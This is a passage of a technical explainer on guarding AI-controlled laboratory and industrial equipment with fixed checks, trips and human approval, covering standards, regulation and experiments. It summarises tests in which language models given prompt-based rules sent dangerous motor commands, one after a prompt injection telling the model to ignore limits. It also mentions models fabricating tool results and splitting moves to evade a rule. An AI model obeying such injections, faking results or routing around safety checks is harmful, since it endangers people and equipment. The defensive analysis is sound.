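A learned check can also help people write better fixed checks. TR 5469 notes that people can sometimes extract what a model has learned and implement it as ordinary software. For example, if the learned check repeatedly rejects a pair of chemicals and a chemist agrees, people can add the pair to a table of forbidden combinations, so that blocking it no longer depends on the model.

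The main weakness of this design is that people may drop other precautions once the learned check has caught a few wrong bottles. Staff may stop reading labels, or a manager may decide that the odd-sized connectors are an unnecessary expense. The fixed checks would still accept exactly what they did before, but more wrong bottles would reach the learned check. The safety case should forbid dropping these precautions unless somebody repeats the analysis without the learned check.

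### What the cybersecurity agencies advise

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises owners of critical infrastructure that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because it may not be reliable enough and can invent plausible but false data. Operational technology is the equipment and software that controls physical processes, such as a water plant's pumps. Nine government agencies from seven countries published the advice on 3 December 2025, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC).

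This is advice, not law, and it does not rule out all AI near safety equipment. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that some modern controllers already run small predictive models for tasks such as detecting anomalies and keeping equipment in a known safe state. They describe language models as running mostly in business networks, away from the machinery. Their definition of AI is broad enough to include even some conventional safety systems that use fixed logic and no machine learning.

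Whether a refusals-only check follows the advice depends on what the safety case assumes. Refusing a pour is a safety decision in the ordinary sense, but the advice seems to leave room for a learned check if the laboratory would be acceptably safe with it switched off, because the check then only adds protection. Otherwise, the laboratory's safety depends on a model's decision.

The agencies also want owners to set thresholds at which the system falls back to non-AI control, such as a minimum level of AI performance. For the vessel, the harness could switch the heater to an ordinary temperature controller if the model hasn't answered for 30 seconds or if the oil is more than 4 °C from its target. A fixed program should check both conditions, because a failing model can't reliably measure its own performance. An ordinary controller can't read labels, so the fallback for the image model is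 to refuse the pour and call a person. Staff could also show the camera a set of known wrong bottles every morning and suspend automatic pouring if the model misses too many.

Falling back to people may not work. The agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode the manual skills operators need when it fails, and that when AI acts directly on the equipment, problems can escalate before operators notice them. They therefore recommend limiting active control by AI without a person in the loop and preserving the ability to run the plant without AI.

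They also tell operators to compare the false alarm rate with how often real errors occur. If 10 of 10,000 pours use the wrong bottle, a check that catches nine of them and wrongly refuses 2 percent of the good pours will refuse about 209 pours, and only nine of those refusals, or about one in 23, will be correct. A technician who has released twenty good bottles in a row may well release the next one without looking, so reducing false refusals could prevent more accidents than slightly improving detection.

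### How standards classify AI in a safety function

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and process plants, machinery and cars have their own standards based on or related to it. TR 5469 notes that such mature standards don't yet deal with AI, and that some forbid it. It proposes a classification to fill the gap, with usage levels that describe how close the AI is to the safety function, which brings the equipment to a safe state or keeps it there. The examples in the last column apply the levels to the vessel.

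| Level | Where the AI is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, where it can make decisions automatically | An image model alone decides whether a pour may go ahead |
| A2 | In the safety system, without automatic decisions | A model watches the trip's sensor for signs of drift |
| B1 | Only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A coding model writes the trip's program |
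| B2 | Only in development, with no automatic decisions | A model suggests test cases for the trip |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | The language model sets the heater's power |
| D | Outside, with enough separation to have no effect | A model summarises finished batches from a one-way data feed |

The language model controlling the heater is at Level C because its mistakes change how often the trip has to act (the demand rate), which is the report's example of that level. A check that can only refuse commands also belongs at Level C, provided it isn't critical to keeping the risk acceptable. If the safety case depends on the check working, the check moves up to A1, even if the software is identical.

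The second part of the classification is the technology class, which depends on what engineers can show about the AI. Engineers can develop Class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II technology needs additional verification methods, which already exist. For Class III, nobody yet knows a set of methods that would reduce the risk enough. According to the report, deep learning models are likely to fall into Class II or III. A small network that distinguishes two valve positions in fixed lighting might reach Class II, while a general language model that judges arbitrary commands is hard to place anywhere but Class III.

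The report gives Class III the same negative entry at every level from A1 to C. A Class III check that only adds refusals can still be useful, but its designers have no recognised basis for claiming any risk reduction from it. Read strictly, the entry also covers the language model that sets the heater's power. The practical answer is to assume a high rate of demands on the trip and rely on the trip for the risk reduction. The classification also permits learning in operation only at Level D, so an AI at Levels A to C must finish learning before the system goes into use.

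For Class II, much of the evidence will be statistical. TR 5469 explains that testing can't give a hard upper limit on the error rate. It can give a confidence interval, but only if the test data resemble the data in use. To show with 95 percent confidence that the image model misses fewer than one wrong bottle in 100, developers would need 299 independent test cases with no misses, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. For one in 1,000, they would need 2,995. A large laboratory could collect that many photographs, but if its supplier changes to brown glass, the old photographs no longer represent what the camera sees.

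### Dates and legal status in December 2026

The documents that deal with AI in safety functions are at different stages.

| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| IEC 61508, second edition | Published in 2010 and still the current edition |
| IEC 61508, third edition | Final voting on Parts 1 and 2 closed on 13 November 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published in January 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440, a series | In preparation; comments on the draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026 |
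| EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 | Applies from 20 January 2027 |

The third edition of IEC 61508 will be the first to state how the standard applies to AI. IEC's listing for Part 1, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), includes a clarification of AI among the changes and showed the edition as still in development in mid-November. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* puts publication in early 2027. The draft of Part 1 that the British Standards Institution (BSI) opened for comment covers Class I software, and Class II software if it also meets the requirements of TS 22440. It doesn't cover Class III software, although engineers may assign a safety integrity level to the hardware that runs it. BSI's draft scope of Part 3 mentions Classes II and III together in wording that is hard to interpret, so the published text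 will have to clarify how the standard treats them.

The route for Class II therefore depends on the TS 22440 series, which its committee is still writing. TS 22440 is a technical specification, which sets requirements, whereas TR 5469 is a technical report, which describes methods. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German listing for Part 1 of the series, the requirements will cover AI inside a safety function, AI as a tool for developing one, and conventional safety functions that guard an AI system. The vessel's trip is one of these conventional functions. Part 3 will contain worked examples, and the ISO/IEC committee draft was still open for comment in the spring of 2026. A developer who wants to put a Class II network in a trip today can use TR 5469 for guidance but has no finished standard to certify the network against.

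The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires an independent body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function. The same applies to machinery that contains such a system. The regulation also prohibits changes to the settings or rules of safety functions, including during a learning phase, if they could lead to a hazardous situation. It is debatable whether "self-evolving" includes a network that its developers train once and then freeze, so a manufacturer would be wise to ask an assessment body before the design is final. Machinery built specially for research and temporary laboratory use is exempt, so the regulation may not cover a one-off robot at a university, though it would cover the same robot sold as a product.

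The EU's 2026 omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems under a separate law, the AI Act, to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The postponement doesn't by itself change the January 2027 date for machinery, so a company selling a learned safety component could need an independent assessment well before those duties begin.

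## How well do these checks work with today's models?

Few people have measured how well these checks work when a current language model proposes the commands, and most of the measurements come from groups testing their own systems. In the most direct comparison, Tripathi and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory tested four models with the same safety rules, written either as instructions in a prompt or as code between the model and the motors.

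### Rules in a prompt and rules in code

The researchers wrote 50 scenarios in which the model might send a dangerous motor command. They cover eight kinds of failure:

- a position outside the permitted range
- a move that violates a limit switch
- a single move of more than half the motor's travel
- contradictory commands
- prompt injection, such as text telling the model to ignore all limits and move to 999
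- fast moves of several motors without an interlock
- an invalid speed
- a runaway jog, a continuous move that goes on too long

In every scenario, the system should refuse, explain why, and send nothing to EPICS, the control software that operates the motors. The tests covered four models (GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), with 200 trials in total for each form of the rules. The motor controller was simulated, so no hardware was at risk.

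| Dangerous commands that got through | Rules in a prompt | Rules in code |
|---|---|---|
| Single move too large | 9 | 0 |
| Position out of range | 4 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 1 | 0 |
| Several motors at once | 1 | 0 |
| The other four kinds | 0 | 0 |
| Total out of 200 | 15 | 0 |

Only one of the 15 failures came from a prompt injection. Most involved large moves, probably because nothing in such a command looks wrong. A motor with 100 millimetres of travel is allowed to move from position 60 to position 80, but not from position 10 to position 80, so the model has to look up the current position and calculate the distance. If the researchers spread the scenarios evenly over the eight kinds, the prompt failed on more than a third of the large moves.

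All four models failed in some trials, so switching to another of them would not have solved the problem. The overall failure rate of 7.5 percent is rough. It comes from a single pass in May 2026, and even if the 200 trials were independent, 15 failures would be compatible with a true rate of about 4 to 12 percent. It also applies only to scenarios that people wrote to provoke mistakes, and to one prompt of about 700 tokens (words or pieces of words). A better prompt might let fewer commands through. But a final check that lets through even 4 percent of dangerous commands is a poor one, and the coded rules were not hard to write.

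### What does zero out of 200 show?

Tripathi and colleagues state that the result of zero violations holds "by construction". The code enforces the same rules that define a violation, so a command that breaks a rule can get through only if the code has a bug or the model bypasses it. Finding neither is some evidence that the code enforces its rules, but it doesn't show that the rules cover every dangerous command.

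The five checks on a motor command, for example, each cover only one motor at a time. Two stages moving slowly towards each other, each within its own range, would pass all five and could still collide. A model can also get around the rule on large moves by splitting one long move into two shorter ones. This is harmless if the rule is meant to catch typing errors, but not if the long move is itself dangerous. The vessel's range check would reject every setting in a test made up of heater settings above 100 percent, but it would still accept the 80 percent that overheats a vessel full of stored heat.

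The test also contains no commands that the system should accept. A program that refused everything would also score 0 out of 200, so the result does not measure needless refusals. A fairer test would add a few hundred ordinary commands from the beamline's records and count how many the checks block.

Someone might still want to treat the 200 trials as a sample and ask what failure rate they rule out. If a check fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is

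(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the true failure rate is 1.5 percent, the probability of seeing no failures in 200 independent trials is about 0.049. So 200 trials without a failure rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only failure rates above about 1.5 percent. For n trials without a failure, this bound is approximately 3/n.

| Independent trials, no failures | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
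| 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that a check's failure rate is below one in 1,000, or about 4,740 trials if one fails. In a test of only 200 trials, a check that fails on average once in 100 has a 13 percent chance of showing no failures, and one that fails once in 1,000 has an 82 percent chance.

The Argonne trials probably provide less evidence than 200 independent trials would. The code handles a command the same way whichever model sent it, so four models that send the same command test the same lines four times. Counting only the 50 scenarios raises the upper bound on the failure rate to 5.8 percent. Also, a trial tests the code only if the model sends the dangerous command. If the models had declined on their own as often as they did with the prompt, only about 15 commands would have reached the checks, and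 15 trials without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 18 percent.

Repeating the scenarios thousands of times wouldn't help much, because fixed code gives the same answer every time. Testers would learn more from unusual inputs, such as a position exactly at the limit, a missing value, the wrong unit or NaN ("not a number"). In most programming languages, any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false, so a rule that refuses positions greater than 100 will accept NaN, while a rule that accepts only positions up to 100 will refuse it. Random sampling suits the parts of the system that vary from run to run, mainly the model and the parser that reads its output.

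### Checking that the work was done

Tripathi and colleagues consider a made-up result more dangerous than an unsafe movement when a model analyses data. If the model's answer contains the syntax of a tool call but no tool ran, their guard rejects the answer, adds a correction and makes the model try again. After repeated failures, it reports that nothing was executed. In one run, the system couldn't download a crystal-structure file needed for the analysis, and the user got a message about the missing file instead of an invented result. As described, though, the guard only catches answers that contain tool-call syntax, so it might miss a result the model made up without attempting a call.

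On real data from a series of X-ray exposures, this part of the system recovered the distance between sample and detector to within 0.02 millimetres and rejected two calibrations whose geometry was physically impossible. But Tripathi and colleagues describe fits that report success while returning almost the same value they started with. If a calibration routine for the vessel's thermometer did this, the execution guard would confirm that the routine had run, but the thermometer would still be wrong.

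### Approval before a command is sent

The Advanced Light Source lets a language model control a working accelerator, with a person between the model and the equipment. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, called the Accelerator Assistant, which is built on Osprey. More than 40 beamlines depend on the accelerator's beam, and losing it stops work for at least half an hour.

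In the published experiment, a user asked the assistant to open and close the magnet arrays called insertion devices while measuring the size of the beam. The assistant looked up the range of gaps used in the previous three days, wrote a script, ran it and plotted the results. The preparation took minutes instead of several hours, and the measurements took about an hour.

Osprey applies several protections before anything moves. The assistant writes a complete plan before it calls any tool, software analyses the generated code, and an operator must approve every write to the control system. Scripts that only read data run in a separate mode. A facility can also set limits for individual channels and list which ones the assistant may or may not write to.

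However, the operator approves a whole script, which then sends many commands. This script moved each device through 30 gap settings in both directions and waited five seconds after each, so one approval covered about 60 settings per device. If the accelerator's state changes partway through, the approval is out of date, and the channel limits and the accelerator's own protection have to prevent any harm.

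Hellert and colleagues say that the system strictly upheld the facility's safety constraints. Their evidence is one successful experiment, which doesn't show how many mistakes an operator would catch. To measure that, the facility could plant errors in some plans on a simulator and count how many of those plans operators approve.

Operators can also change the approval settings during a session. Hellert and colleagues describe short typed commands in Osprey that turn on plan review or make approval selective, and the framework can run fully automatically when a facility decides it doesn't need oversight. This is convenient for reading archived data, but in a safety case, the claim that "a person approves every write" is true only while the setting is on, and even then approval can become routine. The harness should at least record the setting with every command, and only a person should be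 able to change it.

### Two drives on Mars and six rounds in a laboratory

Engineers had more time to check the first AI-planned drives on another planet. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used Anthropic's Claude to plan two routes for the Perseverance rover in December 2025. According to NASA, the rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* explains that the model worked from overhead images, built the path from ten-metre segments and wrote the commands in the rover's own language. A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth could have stopped a bad drive in time.

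The engineers first ran the commands through a simulated copy of the rover, checking over 500,000 variables. NASA says this tested whether the commands were compatible with the rover's software, and Anthropic says the simulation also predicted the rover's positions and any hazards along the route. The engineers then reviewed the plan and made minor changes. In one place, pictures taken from the ground showed sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, so they divided the route more finely there. Sand is a serious hazard for rovers. The Spirit rover got stuck in sand in 2009 and never got out.

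The reviewers made a better check because they had seen pictures from the ground that Claude hadn't. A trip with its own sensor has the same advantage. A reviewer with only the overhead images might well have approved the original route. The half-million variables are less reassuring than they sound, because a simulation can reveal only the hazards in its map. Perseverance also has its own navigation system, which steers around obstacles between the planned points.

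NASA wrote in its summary that the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners". That description fits Claude's draft better than the route the rover drove. Two successful drives are also too few to estimate a failure rate. By the formula used for the Argonne trials, they are compatible with a rate as high as 78 percent.

OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, connected GPT-5 to a laboratory with much less human planning between rounds of experiments. They wanted to make protein more cheaply in a mixture that contains the working parts of cells but no living cells. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost* describes a loop in which the model designed a batch of experiments, robots ran them, and the results went back to the model for the next batch. They repeated this six times. The preprint, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and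 titer*, reports a 40 percent lower cost per gram and a 27 percent higher concentration of protein.

A Pydantic schema checked that the model had properly specified each design. Pydantic is a software library that checks data against a written description of what it should contain, such as required fields and allowed values. For the vessel, a schema could reject "heater to warm" and accept "heater to 80 percent". It could also enforce a range, but it couldn't account for the heat stored in the steel unless someone wrote a rule that used the vessel's state.

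Buntz (2026) reports in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* that the project ran more than 36,000 experiments and that the AI was not responsible for all of the gains. These experiments don't provide the large sample needed to test the schema, because many shared a batch and a test would need designs that the schema ought to reject. The lower cost doesn't show how well the check works either. A schema may be sufficient when a bad design only wastes a few drops of reagent, but it would be a weak final check in a laboratory where the robot can reach an oxidiser and a vessel of hot oil.

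### A gate that uses the state of the laboratory

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LabEvolver*, check every action of a laboratory robot against the current state of the experiment. Their system at Peking University has an arm with a gripper, a depth camera, a balance and a water-quality meter. A language model uses it to prepare solutions, for example by adding acid until the pH is about 5. Before the arm moves, a gate applies three tests, and the action has to pass all of them:

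- The interface test asks whether the command is well formed.
- The procedure test asks whether the action fits the progress of the experiment. It blocks the arm from picking up the pH meter while it is still holding a test tube, for instance.
- The physical test asks whether the action and the measurement are feasible in the present state.

When the gate blocks an action, the arm stays still and the model receives a record of the violation so it can make a new plan.

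The researchers gave the pH task to three models, with and without notes from earlier runs. Every run in this comparison reached the target, but the number of refusals varied widely:

| Model | Refusals without notes | Refusals with notes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 15 | 2 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.6 | 1 | 0 |

Each combination has only one figure, so another run could give a different result. Still, refusals on the same task ranged from 1 to 15. If some of those refusals prevent harm, replacing one model with another could place far more demands on the same gate.

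The drop in refusals is harder to interpret. The notes include explanations of blocked actions, so the model partly learns the gate's rules. That makes the work faster, and also safer if the rules match the real dangers. If a rule is missing, the gate doesn't block the dangerous action, so the model gets no explanation to learn from. Counting refusals therefore can't show how many dangerous actions the gate accepted. Someone would have to watch the accepted actions and judge them separately. Wang and colleagues name the human-written safety rules as a limitation because these rules may not cover new operations and new kinds of failure.

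The pouring results could help set a margin. After practice, the robot poured within 0.2 grams of the target in 41 of 43 trials with water, sugar solution and olive oil. A rule that limits how much acid may go into a beaker should allow for this error, just as the vessel's trip setpoint allows for an inaccurate thermometer. An allowance of 0.2 grams would be too small, because the other two pours missed by more than that.

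### The Simplex architecture on real machines

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, tested the Simplex design, which can switch to a trusted backup, on a pendulum and a wheeled robot. The untrusted controllers were small neural networks, not language models. In principle, the safety logic doesn't depend on what produces the commands, but the timing depends on it heavily.

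The pendulum is a rod that a motorised arm has to keep upright. A hypervisor, software that divides one computer into isolated parts, keeps the neural network separate from the backup and the monitor. The monitor combines the angles and speeds into an instability index, which is 0 when the rod is balanced and 1 at the limit of what the backup is certain to recover from. The backup takes over at 1 and keeps control until the index falls below 0.1, which prevents rapid switching between the network and the backup. When the researchers pushed the rod, the network drove it towards instability, and the backup kept it from falling.

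The controller has to deliver a command every 4 milliseconds. In 10,000 measurements, the slowest complete cycle took 3.976 milliseconds, which left a margin of 0.024 milliseconds. A longer test could easily include a slower cycle. If no fresh command arrives, the monitor switches to the backup. A language model that needs a second to answer couldn't balance the rod, but it could choose the position that a fast controller should hold, much as it chooses the heater's power in the vessel.

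Nesti and colleagues left out one step of the proof. The Simplex rule tests the worst possible next state, but their monitor tests the present one, so a bad command could carry the rod out of the recoverable region before the next check. They explain that the computer had little time to spare and that their estimate of the region was smaller than the real one. They also tested the edge of the region in simulation, varying the pendulum's properties by 5 percent, and the backup recovered from every state they tested. The problem never occurred in their experiments. This is reasonable evidence for a laboratory pendulum, but without the missing step, safety is no longer guaranteed for every command.

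The wheeled robot drove down a corridor about 20 metres long, using a laser scanner to measure the distance to walls and obstacles. The monitor limits its speed to 1.5 metres per second in the first safety zone and 1 metre per second in the second. In the third it stops the robot, and a person has to acknowledge the stop before the network can drive again. The floor was slippery, so the researchers found these limits by experiment. They ran three tests:

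- They commanded the robot to drive at a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 metres per second, and it stopped without a collision.
- They threw a cardboard box in front of it, and the monitor triggered a stop within the scanner's cycle of 100 milliseconds.
- They doubled the network's speed commands to imitate an attack, and the robot finished the course while the zones reduced its speed.

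Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that the third test may not be a proper cyberattack. The corridor was only about two metres wide, and larger side margins would have stopped the robot repeatedly, so the researchers kept them small. They justified this partly by noting that the network can't command more than 1 metre per second. Doubling the commands, as this test did, removes that limit. The side margins therefore depend on the controller working correctly, which the design is not supposed to assume. The successful run at double speed doesn't show what would happen at triple speed.

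The robot made no false stops and missed no obstacles in these experiments, but these demonstrations are too small a sample to give a failure rate. Three authors also hold positions at and have a financial stake in Accelerat, the company behind the hypervisor, so an independent replication would be useful.

### The F-16 system in service

The automatic ground collision avoidance system in the F-16 has a much longer record than any of these. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes nearly three decades of research by the company, the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) and NASA, and flight tests of the chosen aircraft from 2009. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Defence Blog reported an earlier count of nine aircraft and ten pilots.

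AFRL also attributes 75 percent of F-16 fatalities to controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft flies into the ground, and claims that the system can prevent 98 percent of these. If both figures are right, the system can prevent about 74 percent of all F-16 fatalities. Unlike the figure of 11 aircraft, the 98 percent describes what the system should be able to do, not what it has done.

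Part of its success probably comes from the rule against needless interventions, which gives pilots little reason to switch it off. Needless interventions get much less attention in tests of AI harnesses. The Argonne scenarios contain nothing that the checks should accept, and *LabEvolver* doesn't separate correct refusals from mistaken ones. Nesti and colleagues did consider false stops, but avoided them by accepting smaller margins.

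Pilots can override the F-16 system. A harness should give that power to a person and never to the model. The F-16 system also needs ongoing maintenance. A photograph in the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows a technician working on its components at Holloman Air Force Base in March 2026.

Even this record is a small sample. Estimating the probability of failure on demand requires counting failures as well as saves. If the system had faced 11 demands and met them all, its failure probability could still be as high as 24 percent. The stronger evidence comes from the flight tests, the well-understood physics of the aircraft and the system's narrow task. A laboratory can't expect a few years without incident to prove much about its harness either, especially if it changes the model every few months. Regular tests of the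 trip are more informative because each one deliberately creates a demand.

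## What happens to the safety case when the final check is bypassed?

A yearly test shows that the vessel's trip worked on the day of the test, but the safety case depends on it working every day. If someone bypasses the trip between tests, several claims in the safety case are no longer supported, including some that don't mention the trip.

### The case written out

Bloomfield and Rushby build safety cases from claims, arguments and evidence. The evidence is what people have measured or inspected, and the argument explains why it supports the claim. They generally expect each step to be deductive, so that if the lower claims are true, the claim above them must be true.

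For the vessel of hot oil, suppose the top claim is that the model's commands take the oil past 200 °C no more than once in 1,000 years on average. With illustrative figures, the case could contain these claims:

| | Claim | Evidence or argument | Rests on the trip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model sends at most one unsafe command a year | Operating records, replayed in a simulation | No |
| 2 | The command check stops nine in ten of them | Tests with unsafe commands | No |
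| 3 | The trip stops 99 in 100 of the rest | Yearly tests, calibration records and the setpoint calculation | Yes |
| 4 | The check and the trip fail independently | Separate sensors, power supplies and accounts | Yes |
| 5 | Nobody has to prove the model safe | The trip acts whatever the model commands | Yes |
| 6 | A short trial is enough for a new version of the model | Even ten times as many unsafe commands would mean only one accident in 100 years | Yes |
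| 7 | A heater switch that sticks at full power once in 20 years causes an accident only once in 2,000 years | The trip has its own contactor | Yes |

Claim 5 saves the most work because, with a working trip, nobody needs to prove the model safe, and nobody has tested it for long enough to do so. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue in a position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, that assurance should aim at "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI". Koelemij (2026) makes a similar argument in *When AI Safety Meets Process Safety*. He writes that process safety engineers assume every operator, controller and sensor will eventually be wrong, and try to keep the plant safe when that happens. This is the opinion of a consultant with long experience in process automation, not a research finding, but it fits the Simplex proof, which requires no assumptions about the commands.

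Even the "No" for claim 1 is only partly right. Collecting those operating records meant letting the model run the heater for a year or more, which was acceptable because the trip was in place.

The evidence for claim 3 also has a gap. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish a measured claim from the useful claim that people derive from it. Here the measured claim is that the contactor opened when a technician heated the sensor in March, and the useful claim is that it will open at the next demand. The useful claim follows from the measured one only if nobody has changed the trip since March.

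### Taking the trip away

Bloomfield and Rushby use the word "defeater" for a claim that expresses doubt about part of the case. In a finished case, every defeater must be refuted or accepted as a remaining risk. "Someone has bypassed the trip" is a defeater for claim 3. If it is true, claim 3 is false, and claim 4 no longer matters because only one layer is left. Claims 5, 6 and 7 no longer have a supporting argument. Claims 1 and 2 are unaffected, but they support little on their own.

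The command check passes on one unsafe command in ten, so with the trip in place the accident rate is

1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 accidents a year,

or one in 1,000 years. With the trip bypassed it is

1 × 0.1 = 0.1 accidents a year,

or one in ten years. Over a working life of 20 years, the chance of at least one accident rises from about 2 percent to about 86 percent. The stuck switch adds another 0.05 accidents a year, which brings the total to one in less than seven years.

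Without the trip, the designers would need another factor of 100 from either the command check or the model to restore the top claim. The check would have to fail on no more than one unsafe command in 1,000, but IEC's cap allows a risk reduction of only 10 for ordinary control software. Alternatively, the model would have to send no more than one unsafe command in 100 years. Showing that with 95 percent confidence would take about 300 years of operation without an unsafe command, or one year on 300 identical vessels. Even then, the stuck switch would cause an accident every 20 years.

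### A trip that works most of the time

Most bypasses are temporary. A technician may bypass the trip for an afternoon to replace its sensor, for example. If b is the fraction of time that the trip spends bypassed, and demands are equally likely at any moment, its effective probability of failure is

b + (1 − b) × 0.01.

The first term covers demands during the bypass, when the trip won't act. The second covers demands at all other times, when the trip fails its usual once in 100.

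| Time bypassed | Hours a year | Effective probability of failure | One accident from commands in |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.010 | 1,000 years |
| 0.1% | 9 | 0.011 | 910 years |
| 1% | 88 | 0.020 | 500 years |
| 5% | 438 | 0.060 | 170 years |
| 25% | 2,190 | 0.26 | 39 years |
| All of it | 8,760 | 1 | 10 years |

So 88 hours of bypass, about eleven working days, are enough to double the accident rate. A more reliable trip can't make up for the hours it spends bypassed. A trip that fails on one demand in 2,000 meets SIL 3, but if it is bypassed for 1 percent of the year, its effective probability of failure is about 0.0105. This gives a risk reduction factor of about 95, which is in the SIL 1 range.

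The formula also shows where to spend money. If the vessel's trip is out of action 5 percent of the time, halving the bypass hours lowers the effective probability from 0.060 to 0.035, while halving the trip's own failures lowers it only to 0.055. An owner considering buying a better trip should therefore look at the bypass log first.

### When bypasses and demands coincide

The formula assumes that bypasses and demands are independent, which is often wrong. Staff tend to bypass a trip during unusual operations, such as a start-up, a sensor replacement or a trial of a new recipe. The vessel may be half full, or one of its thermometers may have been removed. A language model that controls the heater well in normal operation may rarely have operated under these conditions, so it may be more likely to send an unsafe command.

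What matters is the fraction of demands that fall within the bypass, not the fraction of time. If c is that fraction, the effective probability of failure is

c + (1 − c) × 0.01.

Suppose the trip is bypassed for 1 percent of the year and half of all demands fall within those 88 hours. The result is

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01 ≈ 0.5.

The vessel then has an accident about once in 20 years, whereas the time-based calculation gave once in 500 years. Both calculations use the same trip, bypass log and number of unsafe commands.

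Half the demands would fall within those hours only if unsafe commands were 99 times as frequent per hour during a bypass as at other times. That may be too pessimistic for some vessels, but the owner will have trouble disproving it. At one unsafe command a year, five years of records contain about five, which is far too few to estimate c.

It is easier to make the coincidence impossible. The switch that bypasses the trip can have a second set of contacts that disconnects the model from the heater and hands control to an ordinary temperature controller or a person. The model's commands then can't reach the heater during a bypass, and the failure probability for those commands goes back to 0.01. The stuck switch is still a danger, so the safest way to replace a sensor is with the heater turned off at the mains. If a trial needs heat, somebody has to stand next to the vessel with a hand near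 the main switch instead.

### A thousand commands a day

The convenient figure of one unsafe command a year leaves out how many commands the model sends. A person might change the heater setting a few times a day, while a model that sets the power once a minute sends 1,440 commands a day.

Suppose the model sends 1,000 a day and one in 10,000 is unsafe, which would be an impressive record for a person. The yearly figures are

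365,000 × 0.0001 = 36.5 unsafe commands,

36.5 × 0.1 = 3.65 demands on the trip.

With the trip bypassed, the vessel would overheat about every 100 days. A better model doesn't necessarily help, because one that makes a tenth as many mistakes per command but sends ten times as many commands would need the trip just as often.

This rate is also a problem when the trip is working. IEC 61511 puts a safety function in low-demand mode if it faces no more than one demand a year, and in high-demand mode if it faces more (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025, *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*). The vessel's trip has therefore moved from low-demand to high-demand mode, although nobody has changed the trip itself. At the same error rate, the model would have to send fewer than about 274 commands a day to keep the trip in low-demand mode.

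The limit matters because the usual formula, failure rate × test interval / 2, assumes that tests find faults before demands do. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* restricts the formula to functions with at most one demand a year and at most two demands per test. IEC's dictionary entry *mode of operation (SIL)* gives the same two conditions, though Lundteigen and colleagues call the second outdated. The vessel's trip meets neither condition, because it is tested once a year and faces 3.65 demands a year.

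In the earlier example, the trip's contacts weld shut once in 50 years and a yearly test gives a failure probability of 0.01. With 3.65 demands a year, the next demand comes on average 100 days after the contacts weld, while the next test is on average six months away. If the demands arrive at random, a demand finds the fault first in about 73 percent of cases, and each of those is an accident. The rate is then

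0.02 × 0.73 ≈ 0.015 accidents a year,

or about one in 68 years. Multiplying 3.65 by 0.01 would have given one in 27 years, so the simple product is too pessimistic here. It can also be too optimistic. Every demand wears the contacts, and a contactor that opens under full load several times a year may not last 50 years. In either case, the vessel is a long way from one accident in 1,000 years.

To restore the claim, more frequent tests would have to lower the trip's failure probability to 0.001/3.65, or about 0.00027. With the same contactor, that means a test every ten days. Lundteigen and colleagues did this calculation for a pressure protection function on a flare system, which burns off unwanted gas. Two demands a year required 3.6 tests a year, and twenty demands required about 36. They consider such frequent testing unrealistic, partly because the tests wear out the equipment.

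One suggestion is to count successful responses to real demands as part of the testing. This makes sense because a real demand tests the whole chain from the sensor to the contactor. But if the contacts are welded, the oil overheats during a real demand, whereas a technician who found them during a test would replace them.

Engineers can also rate a high-demand trip by its dangerous failures per hour, which don't depend on the number of demands. For contacts that weld once in 50 years, the rate is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, within the range for SIL 1. To claim SIL 2 in high-demand mode, the trip would have to keep working despite one hardware fault, according to the requirements Lundteigen and colleagues list. The standard doesn't require this for SIL 2 in low-demand mode. The vessel has only one sensor and one contactor, so the owner would probably have to buy a second of each because the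 model sends more commands.

Designers should count episodes rather than individual commands. If a model mistakenly sends the same unsafe command 20 times in ten minutes and the trip latches the heater off after the first, the trip has faced one demand. The count should begin from the start, because a model that at first gives only occasional advice can be sending a command every minute a year later, and nobody will think of that as a change to the trip.

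### Why a silent bypass is worse

Staff who know about a bypass can do something about it. They can disconnect the model, lower the heater's maximum power or watch the temperature. Suppose the trip is out of action for a whole year, but a trained person stands by who would miss one dangerous rise in ten. The accident rate is

1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 a year,

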